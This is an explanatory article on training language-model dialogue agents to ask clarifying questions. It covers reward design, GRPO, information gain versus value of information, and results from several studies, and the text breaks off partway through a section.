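# Rewarding clarifying questions and information-seeking in dialogue agents

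## Why language models guess instead of asking, and how they are trained to ask

A dialogue agent is a language model that converses with a user and carries out the user's requests. These requests are often underspecified, meaning that they omit, or leave ambiguous, something that changes the right answer or action. The agent can then guess what the user meant or ask a clarifying question, one whose answer supplies information about the request that the agent needs and lacks. Language models mostly guess. Researchers now try to change that with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high reward. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the reward, because a question takes the user's time immediately but improves the answer only later.

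### One request, three decisions

Suppose a user asks about a company's accounts, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" The carryforward is the total of past losses that a company may deduct from future taxable profit. A table supplied with the question lists different amounts for 2018 and 2019. The user means the end of 2019, so the right answer is 73,260. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use this case to compare three behaviours. A standard model answers at once and merges the two years into a figure that is right for neither. A model with a prompt that allows questions asks for more context, is told only that the user is asking about the operating loss carryforward, and answers 131,028. A model that Li and colleagues trained to clarify asks which period the user means, is told December 31, 2019, and gives the right figure.

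The request comes from *PACIFIC*, a dataset that Deng, Lei and colleagues (2022) built from expert-annotated questions about financial reports. Graduate students in finance and similar fields rewrote the questions as conversations. When a question specified several details, such as a year, a region and a type of loan, they removed one to make the question ambiguous, and a second annotator wrote a clarifying question to recover it. Of the dataset's 19,008 turns, 2,462 (13 percent) are clarifying ones. Because the annotators created the ambiguity deliberately, every ambiguous request has a known gap and a known way to fill it. This is convenient for training, but it also makes the ambiguity tidier than what people produce unintentionally.

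Deng and colleagues separate deciding whether to ask from writing the question. When one reply may not be enough, the agent must also decide when to stop asking. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, study all three decisions in shopping dialogues, where a user refers to "that jacket" in a room with several, and the agent may ask about one attribute at a time. Of their 2,483 test episodes, 1,701 need no question, 550 need one and 220 need two or more. An agent can get any one of these decisions wrong and the others right. The model that asked for "more context" was right to ask but chose a useless question. An agent stops too early if it asks about the brand, gets a reply that still leaves two jackets, and names one of them anyway.

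### Why preference training produces few questions

Developers usually train a chat model in stages. The model first learns to predict text, then learns from example replies to instructions (supervised fine-tuning), and then from comparisons between replies (preference training). In preference training, a rater, either a person or another model, picks the better of two replies to the same message, and training makes replies of that kind more likely. Two common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

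The comparison usually ends after one reply, and this works against questions. Put "73,260" next to "Which year do you mean?" and show both to a rater who happens to assume 2019. One reply is complete and correct, and the other has not answered anything. The benefit of the question would appear one turn later, in an answer that the rater never sees. (Some researchers have since collected preference labels after simulating the later turns.)

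Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) formalize the argument in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*. A user has a goal θ and writes a query *q* that may reveal only part of it. Ordinary preference training optimizes the policy for the average of *U*(θ, *q*, *a*), the rated usefulness of a single reply *a*. But the user cares about the usefulness of the whole conversation, including replies the agent can give only after it has learned more, and the policy with the best single replies can do poorly on that measure. Herlihy and colleagues add that raters must infer θ from the query and may get it wrong, and that they tend to favour longer replies than users do.

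Herlihy and colleagues tested GPT-4, then among the strongest models. They first ran an automated classifier on 600 queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It marked many as critically underspecified, meaning that a good answer depended on an important factor the user had not stated. The share is more than 23 percent in the paper's text, but the counts in its chart appear to give 108 queries, or 18 percent. With its default instructions, GPT-4 most often answered directly, however much the query left out. They then set up a two-step film recommendation task. A simulated user revealed a preference only when asked, and the score was the share of four preferences that the recommended films met. Asking first scored zero at step one, since the agent had not yet recommended a film, but did much better at step two, especially when the query had revealed at most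 one preference. A rater who saw only step one would have given the question a low rating. The simulated users always answered, so the experiment measures the benefit of asking when the user is patient.

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) investigated whether training makes models less likely to ask. They took 100 conversations each from emotional support, language teaching and persuasion, and had GPT-3.5 write the supporter's, teacher's or persuader's turns from the same preceding conversation that the human had seen. They then counted "grounding acts", which are the clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements that speakers use to check or signal that they understand each other. The model's turns were on average 77.5 percent less likely than the human turns to contain one. Human teachers asked clarifying questions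 in 3.8 percent of their turns, and the model did so in 0.6 percent.

To find the cause, they trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, and measured it at ten points during each stage. More supervised fine-tuning did not change how well the model's grounding acts matched the places where people used them. More DPO made the match worse, with a correlation of −0.78 between training steps and agreement on clarifying questions. A plausible reason is that in UltraFeedback, the preference dataset they used, 13.77 percent of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35 percent of rejected ones.

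This is decent evidence for the single-reply explanation, with some complications. UltraFeedback's preferences are synthetic, although models trained by DPO on human preferences also lost agreement, by 42.5 percent on average. In emotional support, Mistral's raw rate of clarifying questions rose from 0.47 to 0.93 percent of turns after DPO, a change within the margin of error, but the placement of the questions got worse. Mistral already asked far less than human supporters (3.05 percent) before DPO, so preference training cannot fully explain the shortage. Questions are also scarce in the instruction data, where only 11.83 percent of fine-tuning samples had one in an assistant turn.

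Telling the model to ask questions did not solve the problem. When Shaikh and colleagues added such an instruction to GPT-3.5's prompt, follow-up questions rose from 10.8 to 42.3 percent of turns, well above the human supporters' 27.9 percent. The model still did not ask clarifying questions at the same points in the conversation as people did.

Real chat logs also suggest that when a model asks matters more than how often. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots clarify in about 2 percent of their turns. Human assistants in a comparison dataset of booking-style dialogues did so about as often, so a low rate is not a fault in itself. The researchers then assembled 1,740 opening messages from real users, sorted by whether the user later had to correct, clarify or follow up. Models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the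 initiative on only 2.22 percent of the messages that called for it, and correctly refrained on 96.09 percent of those that didn't. The sorting relied on a forecasting model that does only modestly better than chance, but the researchers kept only messages for which its forecast had proved correct.

### What early guesses cost

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models perform when they receive instructions gradually. They split 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems, into small pieces. A simulated user gave the general aim first and then at most one further piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39 percent lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. When models received the same pieces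 in a single message, they kept 95.1 percent of their original performance, so the splitting alone does not explain the drop.

Answering too early appears to cause much of the loss in performance. In the coding and arithmetic tasks, conversations in which the model first tried a full answer in the first fifth scored 30.9 out of 100 on average, while those in which it waited until the last fifth scored 64.4. This comparison is observational, so the two groups may differ in other ways. A second test provides stronger evidence. When the user restated every piece of the instruction in one final message, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still far below the 93.0 it reached when given the complete instruction at the start. The model had all the information by then, but its earlier attempts were still in the conversation, and models tend to build on them.

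The simulated user in these experiments supplied the missing information whether or not the model asked, so the models only had to wait. Ordinary users volunteer less, so an agent that neither waits nor asks may never get the information.

Newer models have the same problem when they work as agents with tools. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from the GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 families on complete and incomplete versions of 48 computer tasks. Each model ran in four different harnesses, the software that feeds a model its context and executes its tool calls. Success fell from 76.5 percent with full information to between 0 and 33.7 percent, depending on what was missing. Agents asked for clarification in only 8.5 to 10.7 percent of underspecified runs on three harnesses and 26.6 percent on the fourth, so the harness, as well as the model, affects how often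 agents ask. Nobody answered these requests, so an agent that sensibly paused to ask could still count as a failure. The 0 percent result comes from tasks whose instructions left out a restriction, such as which files the agent may open. Agents completed 77.5 percent of those tasks and broke the unstated restriction in every one they completed. Nothing in these instructions looks unclear, so an agent would have to suspect that something was missing before it could ask.

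### The training loop

Reinforcement learning addresses the problem by including the later turns of the conversation in training. Most of the methods use the same loop, which the carryforward request can illustrate.

Each training example pairs a request with a hidden intent, a full statement of what the user meant. The model in training, called the policy, receives the request and the table but not the intent. At each turn it writes either a clarifying question or a final answer. A question goes to a user simulator, usually another language model, which is given the intent and replies as the user would. The reply joins the conversation, and the policy writes again. A final answer ends the conversation, and a scoring rule turns the result into a reward. One complete pass from request to final answer is called a rollout.

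Li and colleagues use GPT-4o as the simulator. They instruct it to answer only what was asked, in fewer than 20 words, to reveal no figures, and to push back on vague questions. So if the policy asks "Which year?", the simulator answers "2019", but if the policy asks for more details, the simulator tells it to be specific. The policy may ask up to three questions, and part of the reward measures the word overlap between its answer and the correct one. How well such a simulator represents real people is a separate problem.

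Asking earns a higher reward than guessing only when users' intents vary in ways that the request and the table do not reveal. If the user in every training example meant the latest year in the table, the policy could get the full reward by always guessing that year, without ever asking.

### GRPO with four rollouts

The reward has to become a change in the policy, and many of the methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for this. GRPO samples several rollouts of the same request and judges each against the group's average. If rollout *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

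$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Training then raises the probability of every token (a word or word fragment) that the policy wrote in rollouts with a positive advantage, and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. Two safeguards keep the changes small. Clipping removes the incentive to shift a token's probability too far in one update, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a frozen copy of an earlier model.

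Khebour and Krishnaswamy give 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, subtract 0.1 per question, and sample four rollouts per request. Under those rules a group for the carryforward request might look like this (the rollouts are invented for illustration):

| What the policy does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses the 2019 figure at once, correctly | 1.0 | +0.70 |
| Merges the two years at once | −1.0 | −1.73 |
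| Asks which year, then answers correctly | 0.9 | +0.58 |
| Asks for more context, then asks which year, then answers correctly | 0.8 | +0.45 |

The mean reward is 0.425 and the standard deviation is about 0.83. The lucky guess gets the highest reward because it was right and had no penalty for asking a question. But if users mean either year equally often, picking one of the two figures earns 1 half the time and −1 the other half, which averages to 0 over many requests. Asking which year and then answering correctly earns 0.9 every time.

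The useless request for more context also gets a positive advantage, because this form of GRPO gives every turn in a rollout the same advantage. Working out which turn deserves credit or blame for a result is called the credit assignment problem, and several of the rewards for asking are mainly meant to address it.

Another weakness of GRPO is that it gets no learning signal from a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward. If all four rollouts had merged the two years, each would have earned −1.0 and every advantage would have been zero. Asking a question might have led to a better answer, but GRPO can reinforce only what the policy tries. This is a particular problem for models that rarely ask questions at the start of training. One remedy is to begin with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations that contain clarifying questions, as Li and colleagues do.

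### Two ask rates

A single count of questions says little about whether an agent asks well. Researchers therefore report two figures. The ask rate on ambiguous requests is the share of ambiguous requests on which the agent asks at least one question, and higher is better. The ask rate on clear requests is the share of clear requests on which it asks anyway, and lower is better. Li and colleagues measured both for one untrained 7-billion-parameter model under three prompts, on 1,952 PACIFIC questions:

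| Prompt | Ask rate, ambiguous | Ask rate, clear | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Always ask first, then answer | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Choose at each turn | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |

Always asking gives a perfect ask rate on ambiguous requests but the worst answers of the three. When the model is free to choose, it asks more often on clear requests than on ambiguous ones. Khebour and Krishnaswamy found a stronger form of the same pattern in their shopping dialogues, where an untrained model asked on 51.9 percent of clear episodes and 26.1 percent of ambiguous ones. Most of those questions were offers to add an item to the cart or to help with something else, so an ask rate also depends on what the researchers count as a question.

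Evaluating trained agents also requires both figures. In *CLEAT* (2026), methods with similar ask rates on vague instructions differed substantially in how often they correctly judged whether a question was needed, measured across both vague and complete instructions.

The mix of requests also affects how often a model asks unnecessarily. About 16 percent of the PACIFIC questions in the table are ambiguous. At that proportion, when the model decided for itself whether to ask, roughly 87 percent of the conversations in which it asked involved requests that were already clear.

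## What a question is worth

A question is worth asking if the expected improvement in the agent's answer outweighs the user's effort in replying. Two measures of this benefit, both older than language models, are expected information gain and value of information. Expected information gain is how much a question is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty about what the user wants. Value of information is how much it is expected to improve the agent's final choice. The two often favour the same questions, but a question can greatly reduce the agent's uncertainty without improving its choice.

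### Measuring uncertainty

Suppose a user mentions "that jacket" to a shopping agent, and four jackets match. Two are black and two are brown. In each colour, one has a zip and one has buttons, and only the black jacket with the zip has a hood. The agent considers all four equally likely. It gets +1 for naming the right jacket, −1 for naming a wrong one, and −0.1 for each question it asks, as in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's training rewards.

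Let θ stand for the user's intent (here, the jacket the user means) and *b*(θ) for the probability that the agent gives it. The agent's uncertainty is the entropy of this belief, measured in bits:

$$H(b) = -\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,\log_2 b(\theta)$$

An agent choosing among four equally likely jackets has 2 bits of uncertainty. With two equally likely jackets, it has 1 bit, and when it is certain, it has 0. When yes-or-no questions can split the options evenly, as they can here, the number of bits is the number of questions the agent needs.

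A question *x* can draw different replies *y*. If *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of each reply, and *b*ᵧ is what the agent would believe after hearing it, the expected information gain is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(b) - \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, H(b_y)$$

If the user is equally likely to want any of four jackets, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. "Is it black or brown?" leaves two jackets whatever the user says, so it gains 2 − 1 = 1 bit. "Does it have a hood?" identifies the jacket one time in four and otherwise leaves three, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the hood question gains about 0.81 bits.

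The expected gain is never negative, but a particular reply can leave the agent less certain than before. If the agent is 90 percent sure of one jacket and hears "no, not that one", its entropy rises from 0.63 to 1.58 bits, because the other three are now equally likely. If researchers use the gain from an actual reply as a training reward, a sensible question can therefore receive a negative score.

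The measure comes from Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), which derived it from Claude Shannon's work on information. Lindley applied it to experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. A shopping agent has to make a decision, which entropy doesn't account for.

### Measuring the improvement in the choice

Value of information starts from the decision. Let *R*(*a*, θ) be the reward for a final action *a* when the user's intent is θ. Then

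$$\text{VoI}(x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, \max_a \sum_\theta b_y(\theta) R(a,\theta) \;-\; \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta) R(a,\theta)$$

The part before the minus sign is the average reward if the agent hears the reply and then takes the best action available. The part after it is the average reward for the best action the agent can take without asking. Asking is worthwhile if the difference exceeds the penalty for asking.

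An immediate guess at the jacket is right a quarter of the time and earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on average. After the colour question, a guess is right half the time and earns 0 on average. The question is therefore worth 0.5, or 0.4 after subtracting the 0.1 penalty for asking.

If a reply revealed the intent outright, the agent could always choose correctly. The improvement this would bring is the expected value of perfect information:

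$$\text{EVPI} = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\max_a R(a,\theta) \;-\; \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta) R(a,\theta)$$

For the jackets, the most that any series of questions can be worth is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5, before any deduction for asking them. Calculating this limit is a quick way to test whether to ask any questions about a request.

The value of information can also mean its buying price, the most a decision-maker should pay for it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes this from the increase in expected utility. The two can differ when the decision-maker cares about risk. Here the reward and the question cost add up on one scale, so both measures are 0.5 for the colour question.

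### Looking one question further ahead

The hood question is also worth 0.5, even though it gains less information than the colour question. The user says yes one time in four, which identifies the jacket, and otherwise the agent must guess among the remaining three. It is therefore right with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5. In general, if a question sorts *n* equally likely options into *k* groups, an immediate guess after the answer is right with probability *k*/*n*, however uneven the groups are.

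The colour question proves better once the agent may ask again. If the agent always gets truthful replies to two-way questions, and answers as soon as it is certain, the average reward after all costs is:

| First question | Information gain | Guess straight after | At most one more question | At most two more questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (two and two) | 1 bit | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hood (three and one) | 0.81 bits | −0.1 | 0.325 | 0.775 |

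After the colour question, asking about the zip always identifies the jacket, for a reward of 1 minus 0.2, or 0.8. After a "no" to the hood question, three jackets remain. One more question can only split them into two and one, so the agent still guesses wrong a third of the time. If the agent can ask a third question, it can always identify the jacket, and the even split leads by only 0.025 because the hood route needs 2.25 questions on average instead of 2. The even split therefore helps most when the agent can ask few questions.

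Looking only one step ahead can also make an agent stop asking questions too soon. If the penalty for each question rises to 0.6, a one-step calculation rejects the colour question, which is worth only 0.5, and the agent guesses, for an average reward of −0.5. Asking both questions and then answering would give 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The one-step calculation misses this because it ignores the zip question, which is worth 1.0 once the agent knows the colour.

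### Information that changes nothing

Now suppose the user asks, "How much is that jacket?" The agent has established that the jacket is brown, and both brown jackets cost $80. Asking about the zip would still gain a full bit by identifying the exact jacket, but the agent would say "$80" after either reply. The value of the question is therefore 0, and asking it loses 0.1.

Van Rooy points out in *Utility, informativity and protocols* that the expected value of a question is never negative, and that it is zero only if no answer would change the agent's choice of action.

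The reverse mismatch occurs when mistakes do a lot of harm. Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure which of two files the user wants deleted, and the reward is 1 for deleting the right file and −100 for deleting the wrong one. Its remaining uncertainty is only 0.29 bits, but the average reward for deleting now is −4.05. Asking first would raise the reward to 1, before any penalty for asking, so the question is worth 5.05.

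One partial remedy is to measure uncertainty about the right answer instead of uncertainty about the user's intent. If the agent considers possible prices instead of possible jackets, it has no uncertainty left, so asking about the zip gains no information. This solves the price problem but not the file problem, because entropy doesn't measure how bad an error would be.

Van Rooy also describes a result by the statistician José-Miguel Bernardo showing when the two measures agree. Bernardo considered a weather forecaster who announces a probability for each outcome and wants to earn as much as possible. If the reward depends only on the probability given to what actually happens, and the forecaster does best by reporting honestly, then the reward must be a logarithm of that probability, apart from constants. Under such a reward, the value of a question equals its expected information gain.

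Suppose the agent in the jacket example states a probability for each jacket, and its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave the right one. With four equal probabilities, it scores −2. Its score rises to −1 after the colour question and to an average of −1.19 after the hood question. These improvements of 1 and 0.81 equal the questions' information gains in bits, so information gain is the value of a question to an agent whose only task is to state accurate probabilities.

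### Conversation as a choice between asking and acting

*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) describes spoken dialogue systems built on this kind of reasoning at Microsoft. The systems estimate what the user wants, whether the user is addressing them, and whether they have recognized the words correctly. They then compare the expected utility of several moves, including carrying out the request, asking the user to repeat it, confirming a guess and doing nothing. The utilities can come from experiments with users or from asking them directly.

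One prototype acts as a receptionist. A visitor says they have come to see Fred Smith and asks the system to contact him. The speech recognizer garbles the end of the request, but a visit is still by far the most likely goal, so the system offers to call Smith. Another visitor rambles about a friend on the third floor, and the recognizer does badly. The most likely goal, getting directions, has a probability of only about one half, so asking the visitor to repeat the request has the highest expected utility.

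The second prototype controls PowerPoint slides. When the user keeps correcting it, its best action at first is to ask for confirmation. After the third turn, it is better to step outside the conversation and look for the cause of the problem, because repeated failure is evidence that another question of the same kind will fail too.

Paek and Horvitz use value of information to decide what evidence to seek next. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible sequence of observations, so they look only one step ahead. Earlier work on diagnosis had found this approximation reasonable. They note that some versions simplify further by just minimizing entropy. They illustrate how the method behaves with sample interactions but report no success rates, so it is unclear how much the method helps.

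### Ranking questions from a forum

A different difficulty in text conversations is that nobody can list everything a user might mean or say. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, drew the possibilities from similar past conversations. They collected 77,097 examples from three technical forums on StackExchange, each containing a post, a clarifying question and its answer.

In the paper's opening example, someone wants help configuring environment variables on the Ubuntu operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking about the make of the wifi card is not, because the answer is unlikely to matter. Asking whether the person runs one particular version with one particular kernel is too specific, since the helper would learn little from a "no". This is the same problem as with the question about the hood, but more extreme.

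For a new post *p*, a search engine retrieves the ten most similar posts, and the questions and answers attached to them become the candidates. Rao and Daumé then score each question *q* by

$$\text{EVPI}(q \mid p) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid p,q)\; U(p+a)$$

where *P*(*a* | *p*, *q*) is the estimated probability of answer *a*, and *U*(*p* + *a*) is the estimated usefulness of the post with that answer added. Neural networks estimate both. The name is loose, because the answers are ordinary ones that need not settle anything. The formula also leaves out the usefulness of the post as it stands. That term is the same for every question, so dropping it does not affect the ranking, but the score cannot show whether to ask at all.

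Rao and Daumé trained *U* to score the question and answer that belonged to a post as 1 and the other nine pairs as 0. It learns which questions helpers tend to ask, including bad ones. It also doesn't measure whether anyone solved the problem.

To test the ranking, Rao and Daumé hired ten people with experience administering Unix-based systems and had two of them judge the candidate questions for each of 500 posts. The judges rarely agreed on the best question (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the researchers counted a top-ranked question as correct if either judge had chosen it. Their method was right 27.7 percent of the time, compared with 25.2 percent for a similar network given the same post, question and answer, 21.9 percent for one given no answers, and 17.5 percent for random order.

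Those figures suggest that thinking about likely answers helps, but the ten candidates always included the post's own question. When Rao and Daumé removed that question, the neural methods no longer differed significantly from one another. The formula is a sound way to define a good question, but this experiment gives only weak evidence that using it finds better questions.

### Planning over a list of candidates

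If the user wants one item from a known catalogue, the agent can estimate uncertainty from the items themselves. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called CUP. Each test conversation has 300 candidate products or films, one of which is correct. CUP compares the conversation with each item's description using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and turns the similarities into probabilities. A language model then suggests multiple-choice questions about the items' attributes. Each option fits some of the remaining items, so CUP can calculate a question's expected information gain from how the options would divide the probability.

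CUP then looks further ahead by simulating how the dialogue could continue, using item attributes to supply the user's replies. It runs more simulations for questions with a high information gain. The planning score rewards a correct final choice, penalizes turns and wrong choices, and adds a small bonus for information. None of this changes the language model's weights.

With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, CUP found the right item within five turns in 82 to 90 percent of conversations, depending on the domain. The best competing method reached 56 to 70 percent, and direct prompting reached 33 to 42 percent. CUP also finished slightly sooner, averaging 3.7 to 4.2 turns compared with 4.1 to 4.3 for the best competing method.

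Ling and colleagues then removed parts of the planner, which gives a direct test of looking ahead:

| How it chooses the next move | Beauty | Fashion | Home | Films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.4% | 50.6% | 57.3% | 52.0% |
| Highest immediate information gain | 65.2% | 65.6% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Planning ahead, no information gain | 72.7% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 81.6% |
| Planning ahead with information gain | 82.1% | 83.4% | 84.1% | 89.8% |

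Adding planning to a method that chooses the most informative next question improved results by 13 to 18 percentage points. Planning alone even outperformed information gain alone. The jacket example showed why this could happen, and here the difference is large.

Entropy is a good stand-in for a question's value in this task because the agent only has to identify the right item. That item is always on the list, the simulated user knows which one it is, and choosing any other counts as a failure. But a request such as "make this report better" has no list of possible results to count, and several different results might satisfy the user.

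### Scoring progress with embeddings

He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain*, do without a list of possibilities altogether. They represent uncertainty as a cloud in embedding space. Each sentence of an agent's answer shrinks the cloud along its own direction, and sentences more similar to the user's question shrink it more. If Σₜ is the covariance matrix describing the cloud after turn *t*, the gain from that turn is

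$$\text{IG}_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\det \Sigma_{t-1}}{\det \Sigma_t}$$

The determinant (det) is proportional to the squared volume of the cloud. A sentence that repeats an earlier one points in a direction where the cloud is already thin, so it adds little. Padding answers with repeated or irrelevant text barely changed the score, while adding new and relevant text raised it considerably.

The score matched human preferences in 84.0 percent of comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, compared with 81.9 percent for the best of six language models used as judges. On the larger Chatbot Arena, it matched them in 65.8 percent, slightly below the best judge's 66.4 percent. Scoring 100 pairs of MT-Bench conversations took 86 seconds, compared with 132 to 633 seconds for the judges. He and his colleagues do not claim that the score measures truth, and it matched ratings of truthfulness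 and honesty less well than ratings of helpfulness.

However, the score gives an agent no direct credit for the information its clarifying questions draw out. He and colleagues separate information in the user's messages from information in the agent's answers, and count only the latter. If an agent asks "Which year?" and the user says "2019", the year is in the user's message, so it does not count. The score also never falls, so it cannot reflect a reply that leaves the agent less sure. It can help compare finished conversations, but it was not designed to choose the next question.

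### Sampling what the user might mean

For open-ended requests, a language model can write out some plausible interpretations and treat them as the list of possible meanings. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to estimate value of information directly. Its method, REVOIR, handles an ambiguous factual question as follows.

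1. The model writes five interpretations and rates how well each fits the conversation. The ratings become probabilities.
2. It proposes five clarifying questions and imagines how a user with each interpretation would reply, which makes 25 short exchanges.
3. For each imagined reply it revises the probabilities, drafts an answer and scores that answer against the interpretations.
4. It averages the scores, subtracts a cost for long messages and compares the best question with answering immediately. It asks only if asking comes out ahead.

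Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" to mean the expected reward after the reply, without subtracting the reward for acting now. They compare the two rewards afterwards, so the decision is the same as if they had subtracted.

They tested REVOIR on *CondAmbigQA*, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions with answers for each possible meaning. A simulated user knew the intended meaning, and a language model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. In one setting the agent's first answer was final. In the other, the user could correct a wrong answer and let the agent try again. The comparison methods included REIGN, which is REVOIR with information gain in place of the answer score, and a model prompted to reason and decide for itself whether to ask. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model:

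| Method | Questions (first answer final) | Score | Questions plus corrections (user may correct) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Prompted model | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| REIGN, smallest word budget | 1.96 | 0.526 | 3.63 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
| REIGN, largest word budget | 9.06 | 0.536 | 10.21 | 0.556 |
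| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.57 | 0.553 | 3.85 | 0.562 |

The differences in answer quality are small, and they depend on an automatic judge that agreed with human preferences in 41 of the 57 comparisons where people had a preference. The number of questions differs much more. REIGN kept asking while the list of interpretations could still shrink, even when the answers had stopped improving. The comparison may understate the general problem with information gain, because the shared instructions require the model to merge interpretations that the same answer would satisfy. This removes the clearest cases in which a question would yield information without improving the answer.

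Comparing asking with acting also helps when the user can correct a wrong guess. Suppose two jackets remain and the only penalty for a wrong guess is 0.1 for the user's correction. Guessing then scores 0.95 on average, because half the time the user has nothing to correct, while asking first scores 0.9. REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct it, and its total of questions and corrections also fell at every word budget except the smallest. REIGN's total rose at every budget.

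Additional general reasoning did not have the same effect. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. The model seems to have used the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to consider whether to ask.

Unexpectedly, when Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions. The scoring rules did not penalize the extra names, so one long answer could satisfy every interpretation. A question loses its value if the agent can easily cover all the possibilities, though a user might not want to read them all.

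REVOIR did better on *ADAPT*, a simulated kitchen where an agent prepares meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With example users in its prompt, REVOIR met 56.0 percent of preferences for new users and 58.8 percent for users it had seen. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions in this task met about 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR met 49.5 and 51.5 percent, so the examples account for part of its lead.

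REVOIR does all this calculation while the user waits. On the factual questions with the small Llama model, it used between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens, while the prompted method used 2,600. It also looks only one question ahead, and looking further would multiply the number of exchanges it has to simulate. A trained policy can make the choice without simulating every reply, if its training reward reflects what the questions were worth.

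## Rewarding the result of the whole conversation

The simplest training reward, called an outcome reward, scores only the final answer or the completed task. A useful question still increases the expected reward because it makes a good final answer more likely, so nobody has to define a good question in advance. In the jacket example, rollouts that ask about the colour before guessing get a higher average reward than rollouts that guess at once, and the difference is the question's value of information.

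This holds only on average, though. In a single conversation, an agent can ask a good question and still answer wrongly, or guess correctly by luck. Methods differ mainly in how they trace the result back to the question that helped produce it.

### Imitating the questions that led to good answers

In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) sample several conversations about the same request, keep the best one and train the model to imitate it. The requests are everyday ones, such as how to prepare for a job interview, and the missing information is who is asking. GPT-4 wrote 110 short biographies, or personas, including one of an astrophysicist who works at a research station in the Andes. Given a request and a persona, GPT-4 then wrote a personalized "gold" answer. The astrophysicist's gold answer recommends checking the internet connection, on the assumption that the interview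 will be online.

Each round of training has four steps.

1. The policy, which starts as the small open model Mistral 7B, holds ten conversations about a request with a user simulator that has the persona. It asks between one and three questions in each.
2. The original Mistral 7B, before any of this training, scores each conversation. The score is log *p*(*g* | *t*, *s*), the log-probability it assigns to the gold answer *g* given the request *t* and the conversation *s*.
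3. The researchers keep the conversation with the highest score.
4. The current policy writes a final answer to that conversation. Fine-tuning then starts again from the original model, on the questions and this answer.

A question scores well if the user's reply makes the gold answer more predictable. This gives partial credit, which suits advice that has no single right answer.

After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72 percent of test tasks, where chance is 50 percent. When two other language models played the user, the best figures were 65 and 62 percent. The gold answers may not need to come from a stronger model. When Llama 3 8B played every role, it reached 65 percent after one round, compared with 66 percent when GPT-4 wrote the gold answers.

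The 72 percent could reflect better questions, better use of the replies, or both. Andukuri and colleagues tested the questions separately by having the original model write the final answers, whether the questions came from it or from the trained model. Answers based on the trained model's questions then won only 57 percent of comparisons after two rounds and 50 percent after three. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from better use of the replies, although better questions may help only a model that can use the information they draw out.

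The choice of text to imitate also mattered. When the researchers trained the model on the questions alone, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions, and its win rate fell. Training on the gold answers led it to make up details about users, because GPT-4 had written those answers using facts that never came up in the conversation. Training on the policy's own answers avoided both problems.

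STaR-GATE does not teach a model whether to ask a question or answer immediately. The procedure sets the number of questions at random, with at least one in every conversation, so training never compares the two choices.

### Comparing a question with an immediate answer

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) make that comparison in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They use factual Google search questions that several annotators had answered. Where the annotators gave different answers, each answer stands for a user with a different intent.

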